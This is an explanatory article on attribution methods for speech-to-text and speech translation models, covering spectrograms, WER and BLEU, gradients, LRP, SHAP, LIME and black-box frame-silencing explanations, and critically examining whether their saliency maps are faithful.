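# Explaining speech recognition and speech translation models: attribution methods and their faithfulness

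## What does it mean to explain what a speech model wrote?

A speech-to-text model is a computer program that turns recorded speech into text. The task is called speech recognition when the text is in the speaker's language and speech translation when it is in another. Current models for both are neural networks, which learn from examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper, OpenAI's widely used model, on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Nobody wrote the rules Whisper uses to turn sounds into words, and nobody can read them off the 1.55 billion numbers that make up its largest version.

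Attribution methods try to provide part of the explanation by scoring how much each piece of the audio, and sometimes each word already written, contributed to each word of the output. It is hard to know whether those scores describe the model or only match what a person would expect. The short utterance "So what was the next step?" is enough to show the problem. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate its attribution method for speech-to-text models.

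### From sound to a grid of numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a waveform, which a computer stores as a sequence of numbers. Whisper takes 16,000 of them per second, so a two-second utterance is 32,000 numbers. A single number means almost nothing on its own, because speech sounds differ in their mix of frequencies, which can only be measured over a few hundredths of a second.

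Most models therefore start from a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each moment and in each frequency band. The usual method measures the energy in 80 bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and repeats. Each window position gives one frame, and each band is called a bin. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Putting the energies on a logarithmic scale gives a log-mel spectrogram. Whisper's developers used these settings, as did Fucci and colleagues, but a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes Whisper with 128 bins.

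Two seconds of speech become a grid of about 200 frames by 80 frequency bins, or 16,000 cells. The hiss of the "s" in "So" appears as a patch of energy high in the grid, above roughly 4,000 hertz, and the vowel after it appears as a few horizontal stripes lower down. A score for a cell applies to both a moment and a frequency.

Older recognisers often used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) instead. A further transform turns each frame's band energies into a short list of numbers describing the overall shape of the spectrum; Jurafsky and Martin give 39 numbers per frame as the usual size. The blog post *Acoustic features for speech processing* (2026) explains that MFCCs were used because neighbouring bins tend to rise and fall together, which the statistical models of the time handled badly. Neural networks have no trouble with this. MFCCs are awkward for explanation because each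 coefficient depends on all the bands, so a high score for the fifth coefficient identifies a moment but not a particular frequency.

### From the grid to words

Most current speech-to-text models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the spectrogram into a shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the sound. In the models of Fucci and colleagues, the sequence becomes four times shorter, so the 200 frames of the example become 50 vectors. The encoder also combines information from different moments, which researchers call context mixing, so the vector for the middle of the utterance may contain information from its beginning and end.

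The decoder then writes the text. Its unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word, and it is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token at a time and that each depends on the audio and on the tokens already there. It draws on the encoded audio through a set of weights known as cross-attention. In the example it starts from a marker for the beginning of the sentence and the encoded audio, and writes "So". From the marker, "So" and the audio it writes "what", and it goes on like this up to the question mark and a marker for the end. With X for the audio and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens, the probability of the whole text is a product of such steps:

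P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

For "step", the relevant factor is its probability given the sound and the preceding words, "So what was the next". Anyone who has read much English could guess "step" from those five words without hearing the audio. Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model" (a language model is a program that predicts text from text), and they trained it on preceding transcript in the hope that it would use this context to resolve unclear audio. The same ability led early versions of Whisper to write plausible names for the speakers, which were almost always wrong. Many transcripts in the training data name the speaker, but thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who that is. A short round of further training on transcripts without such names removed this behavior.

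Older neural recognisers kept sound and text further apart. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, built a network that gives, for every slice of time, a probability to each letter of the alphabet, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". A simple rule then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the rule with the word "dinner": a run of frames labelled "n" would collapse to a single letter and give "diner", unless a blank separates the two. Given the audio, the label of one frame does not depend on the labels of the others, so the network has no written text to lean on. Its mistakes look accordingly. It wrote "bostin" for "boston", and Hannun and colleagues added a separate language model to repair such spellings. Their system looks for the text c with the highest value of

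log P(c | audio) + α log P(c | language model) + β × number of words

where α and β are weights that they tuned on test data set aside for the purpose. Here an investigator can look at the contribution of the sound and that of the text statistics side by side, because they are separate terms of a sum. The separation is imperfect, since the network passes information along the whole recording in both directions and a letter may owe something to sounds far away from it. Still, an autoregressive decoder has no such sum to inspect. It delivers one probability for "step", with both influences inside it.

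Translation adds another complication because it can change the order of words. A German version of the example is "Was war also der nächste Schritt?", literally "What was so the next step?" "So" comes first in the recording, but its German counterpart, "also", is the third word of the text. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Natural Language Processing* (2023) state that reordering is extremely common in translation and nearly impossible in speech recognition. In recognition, then, the important stretch of audio should move forward as the text grows, and an explanation in which it jumps around is suspect, whereas in translation such a jump may be correct. Some translated words also have no counterpart in the audio. Fucci and colleagues mention "Es fängt später an" ("it starts later"), where "an" is a detached part of the German verb. It is hard to say in advance which part of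 the English recording should count as its source.

### Measuring how good the text is

Researchers who blank parts of the audio need a number for how much worse the output gets. In speech recognition that number is nearly always the word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a reference transcript by a person and counts the fewest changes that separate the two:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the reference)

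Suppose the reference transcript is "So what was the next step" and the model writes "So what's the next best step". The model has replaced "what" with "what's" (a substitution), left out "was" (a deletion) and added "best" (an insertion). That makes three errors against six reference words, a WER of 50%. Lower is better, and WER can exceed 100% if the model inserts many extra words.

The example also shows that WER is a crude measure. Writing "what's" for "what was" is close to harmless, but it accounts for two of the three errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and format before the comparison cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. WER also ignores how important each word is, so losing "Tuesday" counts as much as losing "of". Jurafsky and Martin say researchers generally recognise this defect but haven't agreed on a replacement.

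Translations need a different measure because a sentence can usually be translated well in several ways. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference translation, combines the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores usually run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. If the output is "Was war dann der nächste Schritt" and the reference is "Was war also der nächste Schritt", five of six words match, as do three of five pairs and one of four triples. None of the three runs of four match, so a strict calculation on this one sentence gives zero, although a German reader would accept either version. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such mismatches matter less.

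### What an attribution method produces

An attribution method takes an input with parts x₁, …, x_d and an output y, and gives each part a score that estimates its contribution to y. For the token "step", the parts are the 16,000 cells of the spectrogram and, if the method also covers text, the earlier tokens. The scores laid over the spectrogram form a saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map with brighter areas where the scores are higher. The decoder writes one token at a time, so each token gets its own map, unlike in photograph classification, where a single label needs only one map.

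Perturbation methods obtain scores by changing or blanking part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the model gives "step" a probability of 0.95 (the numbers here are invented). Blanking the first half second of the recording lowers the probability only to 0.94, while blanking the last half second lowers it to 0.20. The end of the recording then gets a high score for "step" and the beginning a low one. Other families of methods derive their scores from the model's internal workings.

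Blanking one of 16,000 cells barely changes the model's output, because neighbouring cells carry almost the same information. Testing every combination is impossible, because the number of combinations doubles with each added cell. A practical perturbation method therefore has to choose which regions to blank, how often, and what to replace them with. These choices affect the result, so a saliency map always partly reflects the method used to produce it.

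People mostly want such maps to check a model's output. In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) consider medical dictation and emergency response, where a wrong word may do harm. They propose that an auditor select the most important tokens, such as names, numbers and medical terms, and check whether the highest-scored frames fall where the speaker said them. If a technical term is misrecognised, the map may help to tell whether the sound was too weak or the model relied too heavily on learned text patterns. They add that highlighting the right moment does not prove the transcript correct.

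Others want to understand bias. The English "I am tired" doesn't specify the speaker's gender, but Spanish requires "cansado" or "cansada", so a translation model has to choose one. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) used attribution to find which regions of the spectrogram push a model towards one gendered form over the other. Without such a method, an auditor can count the wrong forms but has little evidence of what caused them.

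Despite all this work, there are still few methods for speech. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) attribute the lag behind images and text to a signal that extends over both time and frequency and an output that varies in length.

### Faithful, or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

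A saliency map can be plausible but unfaithful, and so lead an auditor to the wrong repair. Suppose a traveller asks "So what was the next stop?" and the model writes "step" instead of "stop". The saliency map for that token highlights only the last third of a second, when the speaker said the word. This suggests that the model confused two similar vowels and that a better microphone might help. But when the auditor blanks that third of a second, the model still writes "step" with nearly the same probability. When the auditor removes "next" from the text that the decoder works from, the probability drops sharply. The word therefore came from the preceding text and hardly at all from the sound.

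A map like that is easy to produce, even without running the model it supposedly explains. Programs called forced aligners take a finished transcript and find when each word occurs in the recording. Colouring in those times gives a tidy, convincing map for every word.

Fucci and colleagues found that their attribution maps for the token "years" tended to be scattered over the spectrogram with no clear centre. They suggest that the model often predicts "years" from a number it has just written, so there is little in the audio for the map to show. That seems likely, but a method that failed to find the right place in the audio could produce a map that looks the same.

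Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. People also cannot tell good explanations from bad by inspecting them because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

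An explanation's usefulness isn't reliable evidence of its faithfulness either, although Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, rightly counts usefulness as a quality in its own right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately show what the model used.

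Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself. The deletion test, for example, removes the highest-scored parts of the input first and measures how fast the output gets worse. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They suggest researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input.

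## What happens when methods made for images and text are applied to speech?

Researchers developed most attribution methods for photographs and written text, and later tried them on speech. Fucci and colleagues sort the methods into four families, which compute their scores from gradients, by decomposition, by perturbation, or with a trained explainer. Any of them can produce a map for a spectrogram, because spectrograms and digital photographs are both grids of numbers. Interpreting the map is harder, and early studies on speech soon ran into this problem.

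### Four ways to compute the scores

Gradient methods measure how much the model's score would change if one input value changed very slightly. With S for the score of an output such as the token "step", and xᵢ for one cell of the spectrogram, the simplest version is

score of cell i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Many papers use the name "saliency map" only for this calculation. It takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every cell. But it can miss cells that matter. Suppose S rises with the energy in a cell until the energy reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the recording has an energy of 2 there. The cell scores zero because a slight change in its energy does not affect S, although removing all of its energy would lower S.

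Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, for example silence, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real recording). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is what the cell added to the score. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026) applies the formula to a waveform and scores each of its 320,000 samples separately. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) applies it to the internal representations of a speech encoder to find out whether a detector of synthetic voices responds to traces of the synthesis or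 to noise from the recording channel.

Decomposition methods start from the output score and divide it among the units of each layer, going backward until all of it lies on the input. The best-known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and received the inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢⱼ, then the basic rule passes to input i the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ

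Suppose a unit with relevance 10 received an input of 2 with weight 3 and an input of 1 with weight −1. Then z is 6 − 1 = 5, and the inputs get relevances of 12 and −2, which again add up to 10. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the relevances in every layer should likewise sum to the model's output score, and that each type of layer needs its own rule. Someone has to choose those rules, and different choices give different relevance maps.

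Perturbation methods, which blank parts of the input, need no knowledge of the model's internal structure, but they have to run the model many times. Blanking one part at a time can mislead when parts work together, and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is an attempt to divide the credit fairly. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for splitting a payout among players who cooperate. With F features, the score of feature i is

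φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (F − |S| − 1)! / F! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Suppose "step" has a probability of 0.9 with the whole recording, 0.6 with only the "st", 0.5 with only the "ep" and 0.1 with neither (again, invented numbers). The "st" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.45. The "ep" gets 0.35 by the same reckoning. Together they account for the full rise of 0.8. With more features, programs estimate the sum from a random sample of the sets.

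A trained explainer is a second neural network that takes the input and outputs importance scores directly. Developers train it on many examples until the parts it marks as important are enough for the original model to keep its answer. It then produces each explanation in a single pass. But Fucci and colleagues point out that every model needs its own explainer, and that the explainer can pick up biased patterns during training.

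### What is different about speech

| | Photograph, one label | Text | Speech-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | about 150,000 (224 × 224 pixels, 3 colours) | a few dozen tokens | about 80,000 for ten seconds (1,000 frames × 80 bins) |
| Visible units | objects | words | none marked |
| Input size | fixed by resizing | varies | varies with duration |
| Usual blank | grey or blurred pixels | a removed or masked word | no agreed choice |
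| Output | one label | one label, or a sequence | a sequence in which each token depends on earlier ones |

Speech inputs contain no more values than photographs, but a photograph shows objects that anybody can see. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the viewer knows where the dog is and can check whether the map highlights it. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) constructs an audio equivalent by adding a burst of noise to recordings and training a model to detect it, so that the right place on the spectrogram is known in advance. Sounds in ordinary speech are harder to locate. Words run into each other without gaps, and a person looking at the spectrogram of "So what was the next step?" would need training in phonetics to find the "t" in "next".

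The two axes of a spectrogram also represent different things, time and frequency, as *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) emphasises. A dog is still a dog if it moves to the upper corner of a photograph, but a patch of energy that moves from 500 to 4,000 hertz becomes a different sound. Methods that treat both axes alike, such as those that blank out square patches, ignore this difference.

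Differences in duration are mostly a practical problem. If a program always divides a recording into 2,000 patches, a twenty-second recording gets patches ten times as large as a two-second one, so the longer recording's explanation is coarser for a reason unrelated to the model.

The choice of blank value is a more serious problem. A short silence is part of how people pronounce "p", "t" and "k", so silencing a piece of a vowel may add evidence for a consonant. White noise has a similar problem because it resembles an "s" or an "f". Setting cells to zero is common, but after the usual normalisation zero means average energy, not silence. Fucci and colleagues have a good reason to use zero, because their models were trained with SpecAugment, a technique that blanks stretches of the spectrogram with the same value. This makes the blank less disruptive, but *Mask-Induced Displacement* cautions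 that no fill value is neutral, and cites earlier work in which the choice of fill dominated the ranking of methods. Integrated gradients has the same problem with its baseline.

The output also complicates attribution, because each word the model writes depends partly on the words before it. Blanking some audio may turn "what" into "that", and the model then predicts every later word from the changed text. An investigator can keep the earlier tokens fixed and explain one token at a time, but each token then needs its own set of scores. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of recognisers that also use video of the speaker's lips, computes Shapley values as a matrix with a row for every input feature and a column for every generated token. For ten seconds of spectrogram and thirty tokens, a full matrix would hold 2.4 million scores.

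### A recogniser built to resemble an image classifier

In *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, Krug and Stober (2018) removed as many of these difficulties as they could. They trained a convolutional network, then the standard design for photographs, on audiobook recordings. It predicts one letter from a window of 206 frames by 128 frequency bins and has no decoder that draws on written text. Image methods should therefore have been more likely to work on this model than on other speech recognition models.

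Krug and Stober had to modify layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to apply it to speech. Many spectrogram values were negative because they had been normalised around zero, and the network rescaled each layer's output in a way that could flip its sign. LRP could therefore count an input that had pushed a unit down as support for it. Krug and Stober corrected the signs and scaled the relevances to stop them from growing without limit, but the relevances then no longer had to add up to the output. The method also required a lot of computation, with about 500 million separate contributions in the first layer alone.

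Krug and Stober compared the repaired LRP with plain gradients on windows for which the network had predicted the letter "a". The maps differed strongly. The gradients marked a broad area near the middle of the window, while LRP marked a few small spots, often further out. A phonetician would expect the maps to highlight the vowel's horizontal stripes, called formants. In one example, the gradients marked a single moment at the start of the utterance, across all frequencies, and LRP marked two small regions that were both quieter than average. Krug and Stober accept that the network may have used these places, but nobody could recognise an "a" in them. The maps for different windows with the same predicted letter also rarely shared a pattern.

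They addressed this by averaging many examples instead of reading single maps. For each letter, they collected all the windows in which the network had predicted it. They shifted each window so that the moment with the most extreme gradient (or the highest LRP relevance) was in the centre, averaged the windows, and subtracted the average over all letters. They called this method normalized averaging of aligned inputs. No letter-specific pattern appeared without the shifting. After shifting, "a" had two formants, at about 700 and 2,700 hertz, and "t" had a brief burst across all frequencies, as expected for a "t". Aligning by LRP relevance worked less well than aligning by gradient, because it smeared the burst of the "t" until it disappeared.

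The averaged pictures are much easier to read, but they show what the recordings labelled "a" have in common rather than what the network relies on. The attribution method is used only to align the recordings. Krug and Stober acknowledge that the network need not be using both formants when two appear. Any decent recogniser would produce similar pictures, whatever it relied on, because recordings of "a" do contain those formants.

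Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, later checked that alignment on recordings in which annotators had marked when each speech sound occurs, using networks that predicted speech sounds instead of letters. For a shallow network, the predicted sound was at the centre of 3.7% of the windows before alignment by gradient and 59.3% after it, or 80.3% if errors of up to 16 milliseconds are allowed. For a deeper network, the share rose to only 38.8%. Krug suspects that the deeper network had memorised its training examples and so did not rely on the actual sound. That may be right, but the result would look the same if gradients were simply a worse guide in deeper networks.

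### Three maps of one sentence

*Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) examines DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, which people used in practice and which is based on the design by Hannun and colleagues. DeepSpeech turns each frame of audio into 26 MFCCs, feeds them to a network with a running memory (an LSTM), and passes the resulting letter probabilities to a separate language model. Markert and colleagues explained only the LSTM network.

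For each frame, this network receives 26 coefficients from the frame itself and from each of the nine frames before it and the nine after it. The input is a 19-by-26 window of 494 numbers, and the output is a probability for each of 28 symbols. An explanation of one predicted letter is a grid of the same size, with a score for every coefficient in every frame. The network's memory also carries information from before the window, which the grid does not score.

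They filled the grid in three ways:

- The saliency map is the absolute value of the gradient of the letter's probability with respect to each coefficient.
- LRP starts with the letter's probability as the relevance of its output unit and zero for all other letters, then passes the relevance backward by shares. A small constant, here 0.0001, stabilises the division, and the results can be very sensitive to it.
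- SHAP replaces random combinations of coefficients and averages the effect of each one. An exact calculation for 494 features would involve 2⁴⁹⁴ combinations, a number with 149 digits, so they sampled.

Markert and colleagues ran all three methods on 360 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. They illustrate the results with the sentence "it has been mentioned but the article is not mine". The saliency map gave high scores to the lowest coefficients and some of the highest, and low scores to roughly the fifth to the twentieth. LRP put the vast majority of the relevance on the lowest ten coefficients. SHAP spread its scores evenly over all 26 coefficients and all 19 frames. Markert and colleagues report that these patterns hold across the clips.

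Low coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and high ones describe its fine detail. An engineer would therefore conclude from the LRP map that the network recognises letters by broad shape, from the saliency map that fine detail matters too, and from SHAP that all the coefficients matter about equally.

Markert and colleagues explain that the saliency map and LRP differ because LRP takes the size of the input into account and the gradient does not. Suppose one coefficient has the value 10 and a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 0.1 and a weight of 2. The second is four times as important by gradient, but the first contributes 5 to the score and the second only 0.2. Both calculations are correct, since the gradient describes how a small change in the input would affect the score, while the contributions describe how the inputs produced the present score.

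For SHAP, Markert and colleagues point to the background sample, which supplies the value for a "missing" coefficient. They used the median over all frames that DeepSpeech had transcribed as letters. Removing a coefficient meant replacing it with that of a typical letter, so a score measures how the sound differs from an average letter, not what would happen if the sound were absent. They think this choice also explains why SHAP, unlike the other two methods, clearly separated frames with letters from frames with only a space. That separation may therefore reflect the background as much as DeepSpeech. They also suggest that with 494 features, each gets only a small weight. This could make all the scores small, but it doesn't explain why they should be equal.

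The saliency map and LRP both scored frames from about the current one to five frames later higher than earlier frames. Markert and colleagues suggest that the network's memory already holds the past, so upcoming sound adds more new information. This is a sensible reading, though agreement between methods is generally weak evidence. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) compares four methods on a model that detects faulty machines from sound, and all four mainly highlighted low to middle frequencies. Those are usually the loudest parts of the spectrogram, which may partly explain the agreement.

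Markert and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, but lean towards LRP because it is fast and detailed. Speed and detail have no bearing on whether a map describes DeepSpeech correctly. They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct answer for such maps, but they could have partly checked them by replacing coefficients with neutral values. If LRP's map was right, replacing the upper sixteen should have left most letters intact, and replacing the lowest ten should have destroyed them. If SHAP's map was right, replacing any ten should have done about equal damage. They report no such test, and without one there is no basis for preferring any of the three maps.

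They did find that the maps might help detect adversarial examples, which are recordings that an attacker has altered slightly to make the recogniser write something else. In their first experiments, these recordings produced larger scores than normal ones, especially for the highest coefficients in the gradient-based maps (which they take to include LRP). A detector could use that difference even if the maps were unfaithful, so its success would not show that they are faithful.

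### After DeepSpeech

The models in both studies are now outdated. Current speech recognisers are Transformers, networks that combine information from all positions of their input through learned weights called attention. Whisper's encoder and decoder each have 4 to 32 layers, depending on the version, according to *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025). NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen attaches a speech encoder to a large language model that had already learned from text. Neither has a fixed window of 19 frames, so the evidence for "step" may lie anywhere in the recording or in the words the model has already written.

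The old LRP rules do not cover attention, so researchers had to derive new ones, usually model by model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 elementary mathematical operations. These cover all 2,729 steps of the calculation in a small version of Whisper, so LRP can now run on that model. It is still unclear whether LRP's maps are faithful for Whisper, because the paper tests faithfulness only on images and text.

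Ranjan and colleagues ran a deletion test on Whisper and Canary-Qwen. Of the eight methods they compared, the general-purpose ones did worst on both models. On Whisper, LIME (which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the results) scored 0.72, SHAP 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.65, where lower is better. Blanking whole stretches of time scored 0.60, and their own method, which uses the model's attention, scored 0.45. They scaled the scores to a common range and estimate that these vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, so the order of the three worst methods is unreliable. The gap between those three and the best method is larger, but the researchers who measured it also developed that method.

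A more basic problem is whether an attribution method gives consistent results. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer called wav2vec 2.0 to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the parts of a spoken command. They trained it nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. All the versions were at least 99% accurate and almost always gave the same answers, so Shen and colleagues assumed that they relied on similar cues. They then took the fifth of the input that the method scored highest for each version and measured how much it overlapped between pairs of versions. Random scores would give an overlap of about 20%.

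For most combinations of task and method, the overlap stayed below 60%. LIME, applied to 10-millisecond slices, was barely better than chance. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent method, but it did not exceed 50% on most tasks. Averaging the fine-grained scores over whole words did not help, which surprised Shen and colleagues. They suspect that neighbouring values are so redundant that each has only a tiny effect, which is mostly noise.

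Their assumption about shared cues may not hold for some tasks. A voice reveals the speaker's gender throughout the recording, so two equally good models might rely on different moments, and their maps should then differ. This is less likely for spoken commands, because the answer usually depends on a particular word. For those commands, the overlap became much higher when Shen and colleagues blanked whole words instead of scoring small slices and averaging the scores afterwards. However, blanking whole words required a transcript and each word's start and end times.

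## Can a transcription be explained without access to the model's insides?

Companies that sell speech recognition as an online service accept audio and return text but keep the network private, so customers cannot compute gradients or LRP. They can still silence part of a recording, submit it again and compare the two transcripts. In *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) developed a black-box method that needs only such comparisons, so they could run it on Google's commercial service as well as on DeepSpeech and Sphinx, an older recogniser. Wu (2025) repeated the experiments on 2,000 recordings instead of 100 in a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*.

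The method produces a set of audio frames instead of a heat map. The set must be sufficient, so the recogniser still produces the same text when everything else is silenced. Ideally it is also minimal, so that no frame could be dropped without losing sufficiency. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) had used this definition for the pixels of a photograph. Each frame is 512 audio samples, or 32 milliseconds, and includes all frequencies, so the explanation identifies moments but not particular frequencies.

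Anyone can check such an explanation by sending only those frames to the recogniser. This is an advantage over the three maps of DeepSpeech, which nobody checked. But frames that are enough on their own may not be the ones the recogniser relied on when it had the full recording. If a vowel lasts ten frames and any three are enough, the choice of three in the explanation will be more or less arbitrary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that one input can have several explanations.

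### Deciding whether the text has changed

Researchers designed these methods for classifiers, whose label either changes or stays the same, but a transcription can also change slightly. Wu and colleagues give the example of "I'd like an apple" and "I like apple", which many people would accept as the same sentence. They therefore label the new text correct if its similarity to the old text meets a threshold, and incorrect otherwise. The old text is the recogniser's own first output, so "correct" only means close enough to that output, and the method can explain a transcript full of errors in the same way.

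They use two measures to judge whether a transcription is correct. The first is WER with a threshold of 0, so a single different word makes the text incorrect. "I like apple" fails because it has one substitution and one deletion against the four-word reference. The second uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. The similarity between two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The threshold is 0.5, which "I like apple" would presumably meet.

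### Three ways to rank the frames

A five-second recording has 156 frames, far too many to try every combination, so Wu and colleagues' program tests only some of them. It makes altered copies of the recording, called mutants, by setting some frames to zero. The recogniser transcribes each mutant, and the program labels the result correct or incorrect and uses the labels to score the frames. Then it starts from silence and restores the frames one at a time, highest score first, until the text is correct again, and the restored frames are the explanation. Wu and colleagues tried three ways of computing the scores.

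Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the first, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one input with a simple weighted sum:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here xᵢ is 1 if frame i is intact and 0 if it is silent. The program chooses the weights that bring g closest to the mutants' labels, giving more importance to mutants that resemble the original. If wᵢ is large, the text tends to be preserved when frame i is intact. A sum cannot represent frames that matter only in combination. Estimating its weights also takes many samples. Wu and colleagues made 100 mutants per recording, but a five-second clip has 157 weights to estimate, so many sets of weights fit equally well unless the program adds a further constraint. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their tests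 on written reviews.

Software engineers devised the second method, statistical fault localisation, to find bugs. They run a program on many tests and suspect the lines of code that run often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Sun and colleagues replaced the lines with pixels, and Wu and colleagues replaced the pixels with frames. One standard formula, Tarantula, then becomes

score of frame i = s / (s + f)

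where s is the share of correct mutants in which frame i is intact, and f is the share of incorrect mutants in which it is intact. Suppose a frame from the vowel of "step" is intact in 48 of 50 correct mutants and in 30 of 50 incorrect ones (invented numbers). Its score is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.60), or 0.62. A frame of background noise that is intact in 40 of each gets 0.5. (Taken literally, the definitions in both papers swap s and f, which would rank the frames in reverse.) The method also adjusts the mutants as it goes. It silences fewer frames after an incorrect result and more after a correct one, which keeps the two kinds about equally common.

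The third method comes from causal theory. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, score a part of the input by how much else has to disappear before it matters. For speech, a frame is a cause of the text if there is a set of other frames that one can silence, wholly or partly, without changing the text, while silencing the frame as well does change it. If the smallest such set has k members, the frame's responsibility is

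1 / (k + 1)

Suppose a vowel lasts three frames and the recogniser needs only one of them. Each frame then matters only once the other two are silent, so k is 2 and each frame's responsibility is 1/3. If silencing a frame on its own changes the text, its responsibility is 1. Since the program cannot test every combination, it cuts the recording at three random points, computes the responsibility of each of the four stretches, and then subdivides the stretches that matter. The result depends on where the first cuts fall, so Wu and colleagues repeated the process three times.

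All three methods end with a sufficient set, because the program stops only when the text is correct. Wu and colleagues also call the set minimal, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that, because a useless frame with a high score enters the set early and stays in it. Sun and colleagues point out the same weakness for images and expect the unneeded part of the set to be small. They may well be right for photographs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, report that explanations from a newer version of the causal method cover only 3% to 5% of a photograph on average.

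### Explanations that cover most of the recording

The sets are far larger for speech. On 100 clips from Common Voice, fault localisation with the Sentence-BERT measure kept 56% of the frames on average, and Wu and colleagues considered this combination a good compromise. With the same measure, the causal method kept fewer frames and LIME kept more. When every word had to match, the causal method kept 92% of the frames.

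Part of the reason is that a transcription contains many words. One patch of fur may be enough for the label "dog", but a ten-word sentence needs some evidence for each word. An auditor learns very little from an explanation that consists of 92% of the recording. The set also explains the sentence only as a whole, so it can't show an auditor why the recogniser wrote "step" instead of "stop".

Wu tried other thresholds on 20 of the clips, with Google's recogniser. These are the shares of the recording that the explanations covered:

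| Text counts as correct if | Fault localisation | Causal | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT similarity reaches 0.25 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Sentence-BERT similarity reaches 0.5 | 59% | 44% | 63% |
| Sentence-BERT similarity reaches 0.75 | 66% | 58% | 73% |
| WER is at most 50% | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| WER is 0 | 86% | 93% | 86% |

The causal explanations grow from 30% to 93% of the recording although the clips and the recogniser stay the same. This is reasonable because it takes less audio to convey the gist of a sentence than to reproduce every word, but it means that the size of an explanation says little without the threshold. Wu concludes that the threshold does not affect which method does best. This holds for the three Sentence-BERT settings, where the causal sets are always the smallest, but not for WER, where LIME has the smallest sets at a threshold of 50% and the causal method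 has the largest at a threshold of 0.

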